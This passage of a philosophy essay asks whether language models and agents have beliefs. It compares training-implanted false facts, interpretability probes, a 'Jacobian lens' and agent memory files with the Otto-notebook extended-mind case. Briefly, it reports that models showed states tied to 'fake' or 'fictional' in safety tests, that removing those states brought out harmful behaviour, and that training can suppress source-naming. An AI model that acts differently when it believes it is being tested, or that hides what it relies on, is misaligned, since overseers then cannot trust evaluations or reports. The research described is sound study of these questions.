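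When the researchers challenged the model, it often abandoned a fact given in the prompt but usually defended one learned in training, unless the fact was very implausible. In one test, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the fact for four turns. After training on documents in which gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the model used that law to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the law as an error when asked to find what was wrong with a text.

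Slocum and colleagues also compared the model's internal states. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to find any consistent difference between falsehoods and truths. The probes could still pick out most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones. They missed every false fact about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. (The researchers point out that a detectable difference needn't mean that the model disbelieves the fact.)

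A plausible fact implanted by training therefore does much of what a standing belief does. It affects the model's conclusions even when nobody has asked the model to make the connection, which an entry in Otto's closed notebook can't do. In the gravity case, the model is more like a student who applies a formula in an exam without accepting it.

Learning a fact from documents doesn't make its content derived in the critics' sense. Inga may have learned the museum's address by reading it, and the critics still count her belief as underived. But the tests can't show that the model's content is underived, because they measure only what the model does with the fact.

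### Words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something closer to occurrent thought. People don't notice their brains adjusting their posture and breathing, but they can describe a plan to go shopping and reason about it (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). According to global workspace theory, information becomes available in this way when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether some of a language model's states have a similar role.

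Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a state tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later. Let *h* be the list of numbers at one layer of the network and one point in the text. The researchers calculated how a small change in *h* would change the numbers at the final layer, at that point and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*

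Multiplying a state *h* by *J* and then applying the model's last step gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score. Averaging matters because a state might lead to a word in one context by accident. A high average score means the state generally makes the model ready to use the word.

When the researchers asked Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens picked out "halfway" and "done", though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. When they suppressed the states that the lens identifies, a model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens picked out "fake" or "fictional", and removing the corresponding states could bring out harmful behaviour that the model hadn't otherwise shown. This suggests that the states affected the model's behaviour, as a belief that it was being tested would.

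However, the lens gives separate words, so it faces the problem that Chalmers raises about concepts. If it picked out "museum" and "53rd", we still wouldn't know whether the model accepted that the museum was there, denied it or was only considering it. Chalmers describes probes by Feng and colleagues that go further. They detect that a model has connected a name with a country, as in the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, but they work only for kinds of proposition chosen in advance.

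He also describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue it with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would normally make both connections, so the edit changed something less than a belief.

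The lens can't show where content comes from, because it identifies each state by an English word. A state that makes a model ready to produce the word "museum" might be about museums or only about how people use the word. Chalmers says researchers have to rely on a theory of content here. Most theories base content on the information a state carries, how the system uses the state, or both. He thinks we could work out what attitudes a network has from a complete theory and the facts about the network and its surroundings, but no such theory exists yet.

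### Unstable answers and the missing believer

Sceptics often point out that models contradict themselves. Smolin and Wilder cite studies in which models chose differently when a problem was reworded, or acted against their stated confidence. The usual reply, that people do this too, is fair because belief requires only rough consistency. In Smolin and Wilder's own tests, such effects also largely disappeared in the strongest models, though weaker models were often more reluctant to say "yes" when the same decision was presented as a bet.

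Keshet argues instead that a model has no unified point of view from which it could endorse or reject its outputs. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token and one is drawn, often at random, so the same prompt can lead to opposite answers. In his view, this is no more a choice than a roll of the dice, even if the model writes out its reasoning first, because it produces that reasoning in the same way.

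Keshet is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, which he thinks requires an agent to treat its actions as its own commitments. Belief seems to require less. A dog can believe there is food in a cupboard without being able to answer for that belief. So if Keshet is right about commitment, models aren't responsible for what they output, but they may still have beliefs.

He also argues that models learn only statistical regularities, because that is what their training rewards. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how it achieves that goal. Natural selection favoured creatures that left more descendants, but people came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them leave descendants. A model might likewise track the truth as a way of predicting text.

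It is harder to say who the believer would be. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each area, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Runs of the same model that had reasoned differently therefore reached different degrees of belief and kept to them. Answers from one run still helped predict answers from another, though usually less well than they predicted other answers from the same run.

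These results suggest dividing the beliefs between the model and its individual runs. Standing beliefs could belong to the model, whose weights are the same in every conversation, while a belief formed during a conversation could belong only to that run. If one user tells a model that the museum has moved to 54th Street, that run may believe it while a thousand others still believe that the museum is on 53rd. The runs contradict one another only as two people might. This division is unfamiliar because a human has both kinds of belief, but it answers the objection that there is nobody for the beliefs to belong to.

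### What each view of the notebook implies for machines

Fodor discusses his robot vacuum cleaner in the London Review of Books. It moves at random and, when it bumps into the couch, turns through an arbitrary angle and carries on. It reacts only to the couch itself, although people may say that it decides where to go. It can't think that there *may* be a couch ahead and turn for that reason. That would require a representation of how things might be, which the room can't provide because it contains only what is actually there. Fodor adds that for the robot literally to make a decision, its representations would need to have underived content and be inside it, where they could cause its behaviour without starting a regress.

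A machine might have underived content. A newer robot vacuum cleaner could store a map and plan a route around a couch it hasn't yet reached. If engineers decided what each number in the map stood for, the map's content would be derived. A robot that had learned its own way of representing the room would be a better candidate for underived content. Fodor holds that only minds have underived content, so if a theory of content implied that the robot's learned states had it, he would have to accept that the robot had a mind or reject the theory.

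Adams and Aizawa's view leaves more room for AI beliefs, because their claim about brains is contingent. They would accept that a machine was cognitive if it had underived content and the right causal processes. A language model might fail the second condition, as Marty the pencil-writing alien did, because its memory doesn't work like ours. But that would show only that the model doesn't think as people do. If a Martian whose memory lacks our quirks can have beliefs, an unusual memory shouldn't prevent a machine from having them too.

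Clark and Chalmers count Otto's entry as a belief because of its role, so they can't reject a machine's belief for having the wrong history or material. But they don't have to count every useful record in a machine as a belief. Otto's entry works together with his desires, perceptions and other beliefs, and a language model would need its own. Herrmann and Levinstein think it's unclear whether models have preferences. A system without goals could draw conclusions, but its representations wouldn't combine with desires to lead to action, as beliefs do.

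Chalmers now avoids part of this dispute by using a broader category of states that are like beliefs and desires but may not belong to a mind. He thinks a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. The broader category is useful for researchers who want to predict what an AI system will do. But it means that even with a perfect thought log, we could still not know whether the system had beliefs in the sense that Inga does.

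For Dennett, predicting a system's behaviour comes much closer to showing whether it has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder quote Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's definition of this kind of view: a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Someone who accepts this could treat Smolin and Wilder's results as direct evidence of belief, at least in the situations they tested. Millikan would ask why the system should keep behaving as predicted. For a model, the answer would have to come from its training, and whether that training produces underived content is a separate question.

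If all underived content comes from conscious experience, whether an AI system could have beliefs of its own depends on whether machines have experiences. On Searle's account, a model that could never be conscious would have no beliefs, whatever its internal states did. Kriegel's account might allow it beliefs, because that account relies on the conscious states of a possible interpreter. Experiments on what a model's internal states do can't decide between these accounts.

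The results might still bear on whether a model is conscious. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that some of its states are available for report and reasoning, and they take no position on subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss the results from the perspective of neuroscience. Someone who thinks being conscious is just having a workspace could count the results as some evidence of experience. Someone who thinks information can be available without any experience could accept the same results and conclude that the model's states have no underived content.

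### An agent's memory file

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, for instance by searching the web or sending messages. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three places where an agent can keep information: the model's weights, the text it is currently processing, and outside storage. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so the model doesn't learn from a conversation in any lasting way. To carry information from one task to the next, an agent can save notes in a file and later add them to the prompt.

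Suppose a travel company's AI agent learns on Monday that the museum has moved, and saves the sentence "The museum is now on 54th Street" to a file. On Friday, a customer asks for directions. The program loads the file, and the agent sends her to 54th Street. We could say, as Clark and Chalmers say of Otto, that the agent believed all week that the museum was on 54th Street, and that the belief was stored in the file.

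In some ways, the file does better than the notebook. Otto has to open his notebook, but the program can load the whole file at the start of every task. This puts every note in the prompt, where it can affect what the model does next. If the agent comes across a web page with the old address, it may notice the conflict without being asked, as Inga would but Otto wouldn't. The file loses this advantage if it grows so long that the program loads only the notes that match a search, because the notes left out, like those in a closed notebook, can't affect what the model does.

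It is less clear that the agent endorses its notes automatically. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) tested how models treat facts they receive in this way. The study placed false facts in a marked part of the prompt of a small model, Qwen3-8B, and counted how often the model acted on a fact without mentioning its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, it did so only 9 percent of the time. When it acted on a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

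This resembles the two-step account of Otto, in which, until he looks up the address, he believes only that it is in his notebook. Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about many other false facts. Each fact appeared in the marked part of the prompt, followed by a document that assumed it. The model treated new facts as its own knowledge 65 percent of the time after training on 100 facts, and 86 percent of the time after training on 10,000. So training can change how a model uses a written record, from something like the two-step account to something like Clark and Chalmers's description of Otto.

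But a model may stop mentioning a source while still relying on it. In a further stage of training, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for not naming the prompt, which they warn makes their measure harder to trust. They therefore used the Jacobian lens to see whether words like "false" and "wrong" became active while the model was using a false fact. These words were prominent in the original model, but after training the model processed a false fact in the marked part of the prompt much as it processed a true one. This is useful evidence that the model wasn't secretly rejecting the fact. It doesn't show that the model believed it, since someone can suppose something for the sake of argument without constantly thinking that it's false.

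The trained model was more likely to name the prompt as its source when a fact concerned events after its original training data ended, and the agent's notes will often contain such facts. But naming a source doesn't rule out belief. Inga may say that a friend told her where the museum is and still be quite sure that it is there.

Critics who reject the notebook entry as a belief because its content is derived must also reject the file entry, though they could still accept that the model forms a belief with underived content when it processes the sentence. If the model has no beliefs or goals of its own, it has no mind for the file to extend. Otto already had beliefs before he bought the notebook, so comparing the agent with him can't establish that the agent has beliefs.

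The agent also depends on its file more than Otto depends on his notebook. If Otto loses the notebook, he still wants to see the exhibition and remembers some of his life, but without the file the agent would have nothing left on Friday of what it learned on Monday. Yet the company could replace the model on Wednesday and keep the file, and the new model would still send the customer to 54th Street. Clark and Chalmers did not have to consider a case like this, in which Otto is replaced and the notebook stays. If the believer is the model, the new one has only read its predecessor's notes, as Ingo might read Otto's. If the believer is the whole system, including the file, its belief has survived the replacement of the part that does the thinking.

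The company could also turn the notes into training documents, as Slocum and colleagues did with their false facts. This would put the new address into the model's weights, which are more like Inga's memory than Otto's notebook. Researchers can put the same fact in a model's prompt or in its weights and compare the results, whereas nobody can move an entry from Otto's notebook into his brain. When Slocum and colleagues made this comparison, the model acted on the fact either way but gave it up more readily when challenged if it was only in the prompt. This difference in role would count against treating the two records alike even if neither had underived content.
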